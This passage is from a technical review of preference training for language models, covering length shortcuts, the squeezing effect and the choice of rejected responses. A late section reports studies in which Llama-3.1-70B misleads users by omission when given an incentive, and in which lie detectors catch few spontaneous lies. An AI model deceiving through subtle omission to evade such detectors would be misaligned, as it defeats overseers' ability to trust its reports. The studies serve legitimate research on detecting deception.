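**Reasoning traces.** Long traces might give a student more to learn from than short answers. The pairs for Olmo 3 Think contained them, and *Decomposing the Delta* also reports gains from fixed pairs with traces. But the 5.7-point gain came from pairs without traces, as did Geng and colleagues' gains. Traces are therefore not necessary, but nobody has tested whether they would have helped the students that failed.

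The 5.7-point gain came from the size-labeled pairs alone. Olmo 3 Instruct's final dataset also contained judged pairs, which could have diluted the shortcuts, but that can't explain this gain either.

The two groups' results differ partly because they used different benchmarks. The Olmo 3 average includes AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark on which the development model gained 22.3 points. Without it, the average gain falls from 5.7 to 3.6 points. Curci and colleagues used no chat benchmark, and IFEval made up a quarter of the 1B student's average. Olmo 3's development model lost 4.6 points on IFEval, so in both studies these pairs were poor for teaching precise instruction following. The math results still conflict. The development model gained 13.6 points on MATH, while the 1B student lost 1.2 on a 500-problem subset of it.

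**The student's size and earlier training.** The 1B student may have been too weak to use the better solutions. It solved only 14.6% of those math problems before DPO, compared with 65.5% of MATH for Olmo 3's development model. However, larger students don't always improve. When Curci and colleagues trained three chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, one gained 0.8 points and the others lost 0.7 and 3.0. Their earlier chat training may have left less to gain.

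The two most closely matched students are OLMo 2 models that had gone through SFT but not preference training. The 7B version gained 5.0 points from a fixed Qwen 2.5 pair in Geng and colleagues' experiments, but the 1B version gained almost nothing from any of the five pairs that Curci and colleagues tried. The generators, prompts and benchmarks also differed, so training both students on the same pairs would be a useful test.

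**Tuning.** The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, strongly affected the results. Curci and colleagues found that a rate of 10⁻⁶ often did serious damage with fixed pairs, so they searched rates as low as 10⁻⁸ for most of these runs. Poor tuning is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But a student trained at a very low rate barely changes, so choosing such a rate because it does the least harm pulls the measured effects toward zero. The final 7B Olmo 3 Think model still improved at a similarly low rate, 8 × 10⁻⁸.

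In Olmo 3's tests of dataset size, performance on chat and logic puzzles stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while performance on competition math was still improving. Curci and colleagues used 128,000 pairs in every run, which may have been too many for some tasks. They did not test a smaller number, although a lower learning rate also limits how much training changes the student.

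Other results suggest that the particular pair matters too. Sun and colleagues trained on narrow sets of math or search questions and tested on related tasks, which leaves less room for shortcuts that vary by topic. All seven of their main pairs improved both 8B students, including Qwen3-8B, which was already a capable chat model. But the ZeroSearch pair failed even in this setting, as did a pair from SSRL, another family of search models.

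### Controlling length

Length is the easiest shortcut to measure, and it appears in both fixed and judged pairs. In Olmo 3 Instruct's unfiltered data, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the pairs labeled by model size. It was at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs labeled by a judge, so using a judge would not have solved the problem.

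The developers limited the difference in length to 100 tokens in chat and multi-turn conversations. This shortened the student's responses and lowered its scores on some benchmarks, particularly in math, but in informal tests the team almost always preferred the model with shorter responses. That model also scored better after reinforcement learning, and the team suspects this was because shorter responses made better use of the 8,000-token limit in that stage.

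A developer can also correct for length in the training loss. *BA-DPO* (2026) adjusts the loss for a bias that the developer names in advance, and compares this with older methods on MultiPref, a set of human preferences. Ordinary DPO made responses 96 tokens longer with a 0.5B student and 68 tokens longer with an 8B one. R-DPO, an older method, removed 77% to 89% of the increase, but it overcorrected and taught the student to favor the shorter response when lengths differed. SamPO, another older method, made responses even longer than DPO did. Checking average length is therefore not enough, because it can look normal in a student that has learned to favor shorter responses.

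### Using one generator for both responses

Contrastive prompts avoid differences between models but can introduce others. The shortcut formula also applies to one model with two prompts, so RLCD advises wording the prompts as similarly as possible. Matching the prompts cannot remove a difference that comes from the requested behavior itself; for example, a model told to be careless may also write less. Before training, a developer can check a few hundred pairs by counting how often a feature appears in the chosen and rejected responses, but this finds only the features that someone thought to count.

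Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from One Another*, make the difference between the responses more specific. Their method, Delta Preference Transfer, has one generator write both responses to a math problem and introduces a particular fault into the rejected one. They presented it at a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. The method uses three kinds of fault:

- The reasoning starts correctly and then takes a step that contradicts it.
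- The reasoning stops too early.
- The mathematics is correct, but the response supports it with an invented outside source.

Because the same model writes both the chosen and rejected responses, its usual phrasing and formatting should appear equally often in each. The generator also doesn't have to be better than the student overall, so the student can learn from a model with different strengths. *Learning from One Another* reports consistent improvements in mathematical reasoning, matching or beating other preference-based methods and distillation, in which a student imitates another model's output.

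The faults can still create shortcuts. Reasoning that stops early will usually be shorter, so a student could learn to prefer longer responses. If outside sources appear only in the rejected responses, it could learn never to cite one, even when the source is real. Using several kinds of fault makes each shortcut less reliable, and adding genuine citations to some chosen responses would further weaken the shortcut of avoiding sources.

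## Whether the rejected responses are realistic, and whether they need to be

Rejected responses may contain deliberately inserted errors, come from a smaller model, or be reckless answers that a model was prompted to write. The model being trained (the student) might never produce any of these. Many researchers have assumed that a student learns most from rejected responses that resemble its own mistakes. Two sets of experiments from 2026 tested this assumption by changing only the rejected responses, and they reached opposite conclusions.

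### Three meanings of "realistic"

A rejected response can be realistic in three ways:

1. The student might well write it. In this case its reference likelihood is high.
2. It contains the kind of error that the student makes.
3. It is a real attempt at the task in the prompt.

These often come apart. Suppose the student tends to overstate how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge.

| Rejected response | Likely under the student | Student's kind of error | Real attempt |
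|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own "about a week" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A very small model's repetitive "2 weeks" | Less so | Yes | Yes |
| A capable model's flippant "Weeks, probably", written on request | No | Yes | No |
| A correct answer about the freezer | Less so | No | Only at another task |
| Random words | No | No | No |

### The argument from the student's own mistakes

The case for realistic rejected responses is that a student model should unlearn the mistakes it actually makes. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that if the student would never have written the rejected text, a gradient that lowers that text's probability corrects a problem the student doesn't have.

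For tasks with checkable answers, the argument has a more exact version. Let q be the probability that the student answers prompt x correctly. Over all of the student's own responses, the average of ∇log π(y | x) is zero. Over its wrong responses alone, the average is

∇log(1 − q)

DPO moves against this gradient, so rejecting the student's own failures lowers its chance of failing on that prompt. Rejecting other models' responses isn't guaranteed to do this. Even for the student's own failures, the guarantee holds only at the start of training, because a fixed set of responses no longer represents the student once it has changed.

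Implausible text also makes for easy pairs, whose weight in the gradient soon fades.

### The squeezing effect

Implausible rejected responses might also do harm. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) studied where the probability goes when DPO makes both responses in a pair less likely. None of the responses they tracked became more likely during DPO, not even variations on the chosen one. They concluded that most of the lost probability moves to whatever output was already most likely, and named this the squeezing effect.

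The cause is the softmax function, which turns a model's scores for the possible outputs into probabilities. Suppose the model picks one answer from a short list, and a small training step of size η pushes down answer r. The log-probability of any other answer i then changes by about

η · (π_i + π_r − S)

where π_i and π_r are the two answers' current probabilities and S is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. An answer gains only if π_i + π_r is greater than S. If the rejected answer was already improbable, π_r is close to zero, and only the leading answers can pass this test.

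The next table shows one step with η = 0.5 for a student that usually gives the wrong answer about rice.

| Answer | Before | After pushing down "two weeks" | After pushing down "ten years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a week | 0.500 | 0.595 | 0.536 |
| Three to four days (correct) | 0.200 | 0.205 | 0.185 |
| Two weeks | 0.280 | 0.181 | 0.269 |
| Ten years | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.010 |

In both cases, the leading wrong answer gains the most probability. Lowering the probability of the plausible "two weeks" also makes the correct answer slightly more likely, but lowering the probability of the absurd "ten years" makes the correct answer less likely. DPO raises the probability of the chosen response at the same time, which may or may not make up for that loss.

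Ren and Sutherland use the effect to explain why on-policy pairs often work better. A response that the student has just written is usually fairly probable, so lowering its probability produces less squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) also links the effect to easy rejected responses, in models that process images as well as text. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the effect to the rejected term, which moves the model along directions in which the loss curves steeply, and reduces it with an optimizer that avoids those directions.

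The advice to use plausible rejected responses must be weighed against Razin and colleagues' finding that displacement is worst when the two responses in a pair are too similar. The squeezing effect, which moves probability toward the student's most likely response, is harmful only if that response is bad. After SFT on good answers, that response is often correct, so the effect could help.

### Evidence from on-policy training

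In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared many training methods. Methods that sampled from the current student, or that lowered the probability of some responses, generally beat methods that learned offline or only imitated. Earlier studies like this one seemed to support using realistic rejected responses. But this result does not show that rejected responses must come from the student, because DPO lowers their probability wherever they come from.

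*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that the better source depends on the task. On-policy pairs helped more with reasoning tasks that have a correct answer, off-policy pairs helped more with general tasks, and a mixture of the two beat either alone. Sun and colleagues found instead that the better source depends on how much preference training the student has already had. In an on-policy pair, however, the student generates both responses, so any advantage could come from a chosen response that is easy for the student to reproduce, rather than from the realism of the rejected one.

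SODA varies only the rejected side. Chen, Wang and colleagues had small student models answer prompts from real chatbot conversations before any training. They then gave each student a short round of SFT on GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, followed by DPO with GPT-5's answers as chosen and the student's original answers as rejected. They used no judge to label the pairs because they assumed that a 3-billion-parameter model almost never beats GPT-5.

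They also took rejected responses from the other student, using Llama's answers to train Qwen and Qwen's to train Llama. They took others from GPT-4o-mini, whose answers they deliberately made worse with a high sampling temperature and truncated output. Separately, they tested replacing the rejected responses partway through training with new ones from the current student. GPT-4o graded the results on a scale where 50 means equal to its own answers.

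| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on GPT-5's answers only | 47.5 | 47.6 |
| DPO, rejecting degraded GPT-4o-mini answers | 47.7 | 46.9 |
| DPO, rejecting the other student's answers | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| DPO, rejecting the student's original answers | 49.2 | 49.1 |
| The same, resampled at step 100 | 48.5 | 48.1 |
| The same, resampled at step 200 | 47.8 | 47.4 |

The student's original answers worked best. The degraded answers barely improved Qwen and left Llama performing worse than with SFT alone, perhaps because a response that stops mid-sentence is easy to recognize without judging its content.

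The last two rows fit the argument for realism less well, because fresh samples are closer to what the current student would write, yet they made the result worse. Chen and colleagues explain that by this point the student's answers had become nearly as good as GPT-5's, so the pairs had less contrast. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different method, in which a teacher model scores every token of the student's responses. Training on responses sampled once, before training began, often worked better than sampling new ones throughout.

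### Smaller models against the student's own failures

The most thorough test is in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes several of SODA's researchers. They changed only the source of the rejected responses and kept the prompts, chosen responses, starting model and training settings the same. Their students were Qwen 2.5 instruct models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

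The main task was programming. Each student first went through SFT on about 76,000 GPT-4o solutions, then DPO on 24,248 new problems. The chosen response to each problem was a GPT-4o solution that passed the unit tests (small programs that check whether code works). The rejected response failed at least one test, so every label was correct regardless of which model wrote the response.

Cai and colleagues compared smaller Qwen models with the student before and after SFT as sources of rejected responses. The post-SFT version is also the reference model for DPO. As a control, they gave the student more SFT on only the chosen responses. The trained student then wrote four solutions to each of 5,000 new problems, and the table gives the percentage that passed.

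| Training after SFT | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 60.2 | 62.9 | 65.2 |
| More SFT on chosen responses | 56.3 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| DPO, rejecting the student's failures after SFT | 52.7 | 58.2 | 63.1 | 65.1 |
| DPO, rejecting the student's failures before SFT | 54.6 | 59.6 | 63.9 | 65.9 |
| DPO, rejecting smaller models' failures | 57.4–58.5 | 61.6–62.6 | 64.7–65.5 | 66.7–67.5 |

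In all 18 combinations of a student and a smaller Qwen model, the smaller model's responses worked better as rejected responses than either version of the student's own failures. The student's failures after SFT, which are the most realistic in the first sense, were the worst source at every size. That fits SODA's finding that fresh samples work less well than the student's original answers.

Rejected responses from smaller models do better than the student's own failures partly because training on those failures does harm. At 14B, training with the best smaller source scored 3.1 points higher than training with the student's original failures, but only 1.7 points higher than further SFT. At 7B, 14B and 32B, a developer who had only the student's own failures would have done better to discard them and continue with SFT.

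The size of the advantage also depends on how the student generates its answers. These are three measures for the 14B student:

| Training after SFT | Greedy answer passes | Average of four samples | At least one of four passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 60.2 | 72.4 |
| More SFT on chosen responses | 62.5 | 60.9 | 72.7 |
| DPO, own failures after SFT | 63.3 | 58.2 | 73.7 |
| DPO, own failures before SFT | 62.0 | 59.6 | 72.3 |
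| DPO, Qwen 2.5 3B's failures | 64.3 | 62.6 | 74.0 |

Rejecting its own failures from after SFT improved the student's greedy answers by 1.6 points and helped it solve more problems at least once, but its random samples became less reliable. This may be because a failed solution shares most of its code with the student's correct ones, so making it less likely makes them less likely too. With greedy answers, 13 of the 18 smaller sources beat both versions of the student's failures. Three tied with the better version, and two lost to it by up to 0.2 points, both with the 72B student.

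Smaller models also did better in most other tests. On four external programming benchmarks, averaged by number of problems, 16 of the 18 beat both versions. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters beat the students' own failures in all nine programming comparisons, so the benefit doesn't depend on using the student's model family.

The results were less uniform in mathematics, where DeepSeek-R1 wrote the chosen responses. For students up to 32B, rejected responses from each smaller Qwen model used as a source led to higher scores on a 500-problem set than the student's own failures did. For the 72B student, three of the four sources led to slightly lower scores than its own failures did. Its scores were already above 91%, which left little room to improve.

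Using smaller models also reduces the computation needed to generate rejected responses, by a factor of between 2 and 108 according to Cai and colleagues' estimates. The absolute savings are small for a student of moderate size. Generating eight candidates for every prompt took 2.4 GPU-hours with the 14B model and 0.6 with the 3B one.

### Mixing the two sources

Cai and colleagues next gave the 14B student rejected responses from both Llama 3.2 1B and the student's original version, choosing the source of each response at random.

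| Share from Llama 3.2 1B | Solutions that passed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 59.73 |
| 25% | 61.58 |
| 50% | 62.04 |
| 75% | 62.67 |
| 100% | 63.28 |

The score rose with every step for both Llama and Qwen 2.5 3B. A steady rise across five separate runs is better evidence than a comparison of the two endpoints, which might differ by chance. About half of the improvement came from replacing the first quarter of the student's failures.

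### The transfer bound

To analyze these results, Cai and colleagues use a simplified model of DPO. Each response is a fixed list of features, and training changes only how much the student favors each feature. They ask what happens when a developer replaces one source of rejected responses with another. Some of the new responses turn the first update toward better task performance and others turn it away. The resulting gain in performance has a lower bound:

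gain ≥ K · a · (1 − 2c) − E

Here a is the average size of these turns and c is the share of the total that goes the wrong way. K grows in proportion to the amount of training, and E, which covers the errors of the approximation, grows with the square of that amount. After the good and bad turns cancel, 40% of the movement is left if c is 0.3, and none is left if c is 0.5. For a short enough run, any new source with c below one half improves on the old one. The guarantee applies only early in training, as does Geng and colleagues' theorem about two weak teachers.

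If the model is right, a near miss can be a poor rejected response because the features it shares with the chosen response cancel. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. One wrong program returns the smallest number. Another returns the largest number but never anything below zero, so it fails only if every number is negative. This near miss and the chosen program both pick the largest number, so training on the pair teaches only about the zero limit. The program that returns the smallest number differs from the chosen one on the main point of the task.

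The more useful contrast depends on the student. If the student already picks the largest number every time, only the near miss addresses a mistake it still makes. Nobody can measure a and c directly for a real model, so a developer can't use the bound to choose a source. The bound does predict that the useful part of a mixture, a(1 − 2c), is the average of its sources' values. This matches the direction of the mixing results but not their uneven steps.

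### Rejected text that is not an attempt at the task

To find out what the student learns from smaller models' failures, Cai and colleagues damaged the rejected responses in several ways:

- They moved each response to a different problem, renamed its main function to fit, and confirmed that it failed the new problem's tests.
- They then shuffled the code tokens in the moved responses, so that the text was no longer a valid program.
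- They replaced the responses with artificial gibberish of the same length.

The table gives the percentage of solutions that passed, using one smaller model as the source for each student.

| Rejected responses | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (more SFT) | 56.30 | 60.89 | 64.50 | 65.00 |
| Gibberish | 57.37 | 60.92 | 64.52 | 65.24 |
| Moved and shuffled | 57.90 | 61.65 | 65.20 | 65.69 |
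| Moved to another problem | 58.65 | 61.97 | 65.25 | 66.36 |
| Original | 58.53 | 62.63 | 65.53 | 67.53 |

Using gibberish as the rejected responses improved the student little more than further SFT did, except at 7B. DPO lowered the probability of gibberish more than it lowered the probability of real code, so a large drop in the probability of rejected text does not show that the student has learned anything useful.

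Responses to the wrong problem kept about half of the original responses' advantage over gibberish at 72B and more at the smaller sizes. At 7B they did as well as the originals, even though their errors had nothing to do with the task in the prompt. A scrambled list of code tokens also beat gibberish every time, by 0.45 to 0.73 points. Much of the benefit must therefore come from general properties of weaker models' code, though the originals' lead at 72B shows that matching the problem can matter too.

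These controls favor realistic rejected responses even less than the previous results do. On sampled answers, gibberish worked better than the student's own failures as rejected responses at 7B, 14B and 32B. Evidently, a rejected response that is too close to what the student should write can do more harm than a meaningless one.

### Matching the student's kind of error

Cai and colleagues also compared which unit tests the different models' solutions failed. The original student's failures were closer than the smaller models' to those of the student after SFT, but the smaller models were still the better source of rejected responses, so the second kind of realism did not determine the result here either.

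A student may also fail to connect the errors in its training data with its own, however similar they are. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to notice and correct mistakes. They inserted errors into worked solutions and followed each with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They then trained the models on these solutions using SFT, excluding the wrong steps from the loss.

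The researchers modeled the inserted errors on real ones. For four-digit multiplication, they drew 10,000 artificial errors for each of 100 real mistakes, and in at least 95 cases one of them matched the real mistake exactly. But the models recognized inserted errors far more often than natural ones. On Sudoku, Qwen recognized 94% of inserted errors and 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, it noticed 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%, often repeating the original mistake.

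Wu and colleagues conclude that the position of an error also matters, because a model's real mistakes depend on the steps before them. Preference training is less demanding, because the student only has to avoid errors, not detect them. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that training against planted errors will correct natural ones just because the two look the same.

### How far likelihood explains the results

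Cai and colleagues propose that good rejected responses resemble the task but are unlikely under the reference model. For every student, sources with lower average likelihood tended to produce better results, with correlations between −0.75 and −0.97. Much of this pattern comes from the student's own failures, which are the most likely and the least useful. Without one of the sources, the correlation for the 32B student weakens to −0.41.

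A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Each source wrote eight candidates per problem, and the researchers selected one candidate by each of three methods: favoring unlikely candidates, favoring likely ones, and choosing at random. They kept a problem only if all three selected candidates passed the same fraction of tests and had similar lengths. The 14B student then trained on each set.

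| Source | Unlikely favored | Random | Likely favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 63.34 | 63.08 | 62.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 63.14 | 62.39 | 61.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.12 | 62.86 | 62.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.10 | 62.07 | 61.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B (the student before SFT) | 59.91 | 59.42 | 59.46 |

Unlikely rejected responses worked better than likely ones for all five sources, by 0.45 to 1.26 points. This is the opposite of what the squeezing effect would suggest, at least for responses in this range. The two findings may be compatible, because all of these responses are coherent code with a fairly high probability per token, and the student's most likely answer is usually correct after SFT.

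But likelihood can't explain most of the gap between sources. The 3B model's randomly selected failures had the same average likelihood as the student's unlikely failures, yet training on them gave a score 3 points higher. The 1.5B model's likely responses were more probable than the student's unlikely ones and still gave a score 2 points higher. Cai and colleagues also examined the size of the gradient, the final margins and changes in the chosen responses' probability, but none of these matched the ranking of sources. The experiments have not identified what else makes smaller models' failures useful.

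### Why the two experiments disagree

SODA favors using the student's own responses as rejected responses, while Cai and colleagues' results favor using a smaller model's. The pipelines are nearly the same, but the tasks differ. SODA used open-ended conversation graded by GPT-4o, where much of the difference between a student and GPT-5 may be in style. The student's own answers best show which habits training should remove. In programming, a solution passes or fails, and making the student's usual way of writing code less likely may also harm working solutions.

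The alternative sources differed too. SODA took responses from another 3-billion-parameter model and never tried a much smaller one. It also did not check the rejected responses, while Cai and colleagues kept only responses that failed. Using the 0.5B Qwen model as a source of rejected responses in SODA's chat experiment would help separate these explanations.

Cai and colleagues' result is also limited because all the students were Qwen 2.5 models and strong teachers supplied verified chosen responses. The best source improved on further SFT by between 1 and 2.5 points. Every programming run used the same learning rate and β, and a gentler setting might have made the student's own failures less harmful. The result is also weak evidence about safety, where Wang and colleagues found pairs written entirely by the student to be the safest.

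### Failures on request and failures by accident

Contrastive prompts may also produce unrealistic rejected responses. LLaMA-7B cheerfully encouraged a user to ruin someone's reputation, but its prompt called for an unethical response. A model that misbehaves without such a prompt might do so less obviously.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios in which it knew a fact and a user asked about it. Some prompts told the model to deceive by inventing something or leaving something out, while others only gave it a reason to deceive. A judge rated the deception in each response from 0 to 100.

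| Kind of deception | Average rating when instructed | Average rating with only an incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing something | 92.8 | 6.2 |
| Leaving something out | 80.2 | 49.7 |

The model readily invented falsehoods when told to, but when it only had an incentive to mislead, it mostly did so by omission. A developer who asked for dishonest responses could therefore end up with many invented falsehoods and too few misleading omissions.

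Luikham also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell deceptive responses from honest ones. Probes trained on spontaneous deception were 98% accurate on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception were at best 89% accurate on spontaneous deception, compared with 93% for probes trained on spontaneous cases. The directions in the activations that separated deceptive from honest responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 between the two settings, far above the chance level of 0.01, so the model represents the two kinds of deception in partly similar ways.

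*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) found a much larger difference between instructed and spontaneous lies. Its detectors scored instructed lies higher than truthful responses to the same prompts 90% to 100% of the time, but did so for spontaneous lies only 53% to 72% of the time, where 50% is chance. At the threshold used in practice, the detector flagged 9% of spontaneous lies by an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those by a 70-billion-parameter one.

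Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute this mainly to how subtle the spontaneous lies were. Many relied on euphemism or selective framing, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the honest response did. In one example, both responses admitted that explosives had passed through a checkpoint undetected. Some of these "lies" may be labeling errors. Lies a model learned through training can also be harder to detect than prompted ones, according to *Did you lie?* (2026).

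Programming provides a comparison that includes training. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) used an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 to put bugs into existing software in two ways. They asked it either for a bug or for a new feature, keeping the feature if it happened to break a test. The requested bugs were mostly of a few types. The accidental ones were more varied, harder to fix, and involved more files (4.2 on average, compared with 1.3).

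The researchers then took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already been trained on other bugs and trained it on about 1,200 successful repairs of either requested or accidental bugs. On a benchmark of real software problems, training on the requested bugs left its score unchanged at 49.9%, while training on the accidental bugs raised it to 51.9%. With a 14-billion-parameter model, however, the accidental bugs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%. The accidental bugs were also larger and harder, so the bigger model may have improved for that reason rather than because the bugs were accidental.

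None of these studies tests whether requested failures work less well as rejected responses than spontaneous ones. The detectors only classify text, and Sonwane and colleagues used SFT to train on repairs, with the bugs serving as problems to solve. SODA's comparison with degraded GPT-4o-mini answers is closer to such a test, but those answers differed from the student's in source, sampling and length. A direct test would have one model write both kinds of failure for the same prompts, pair them with the same chosen responses, and match them for severity and length before training.
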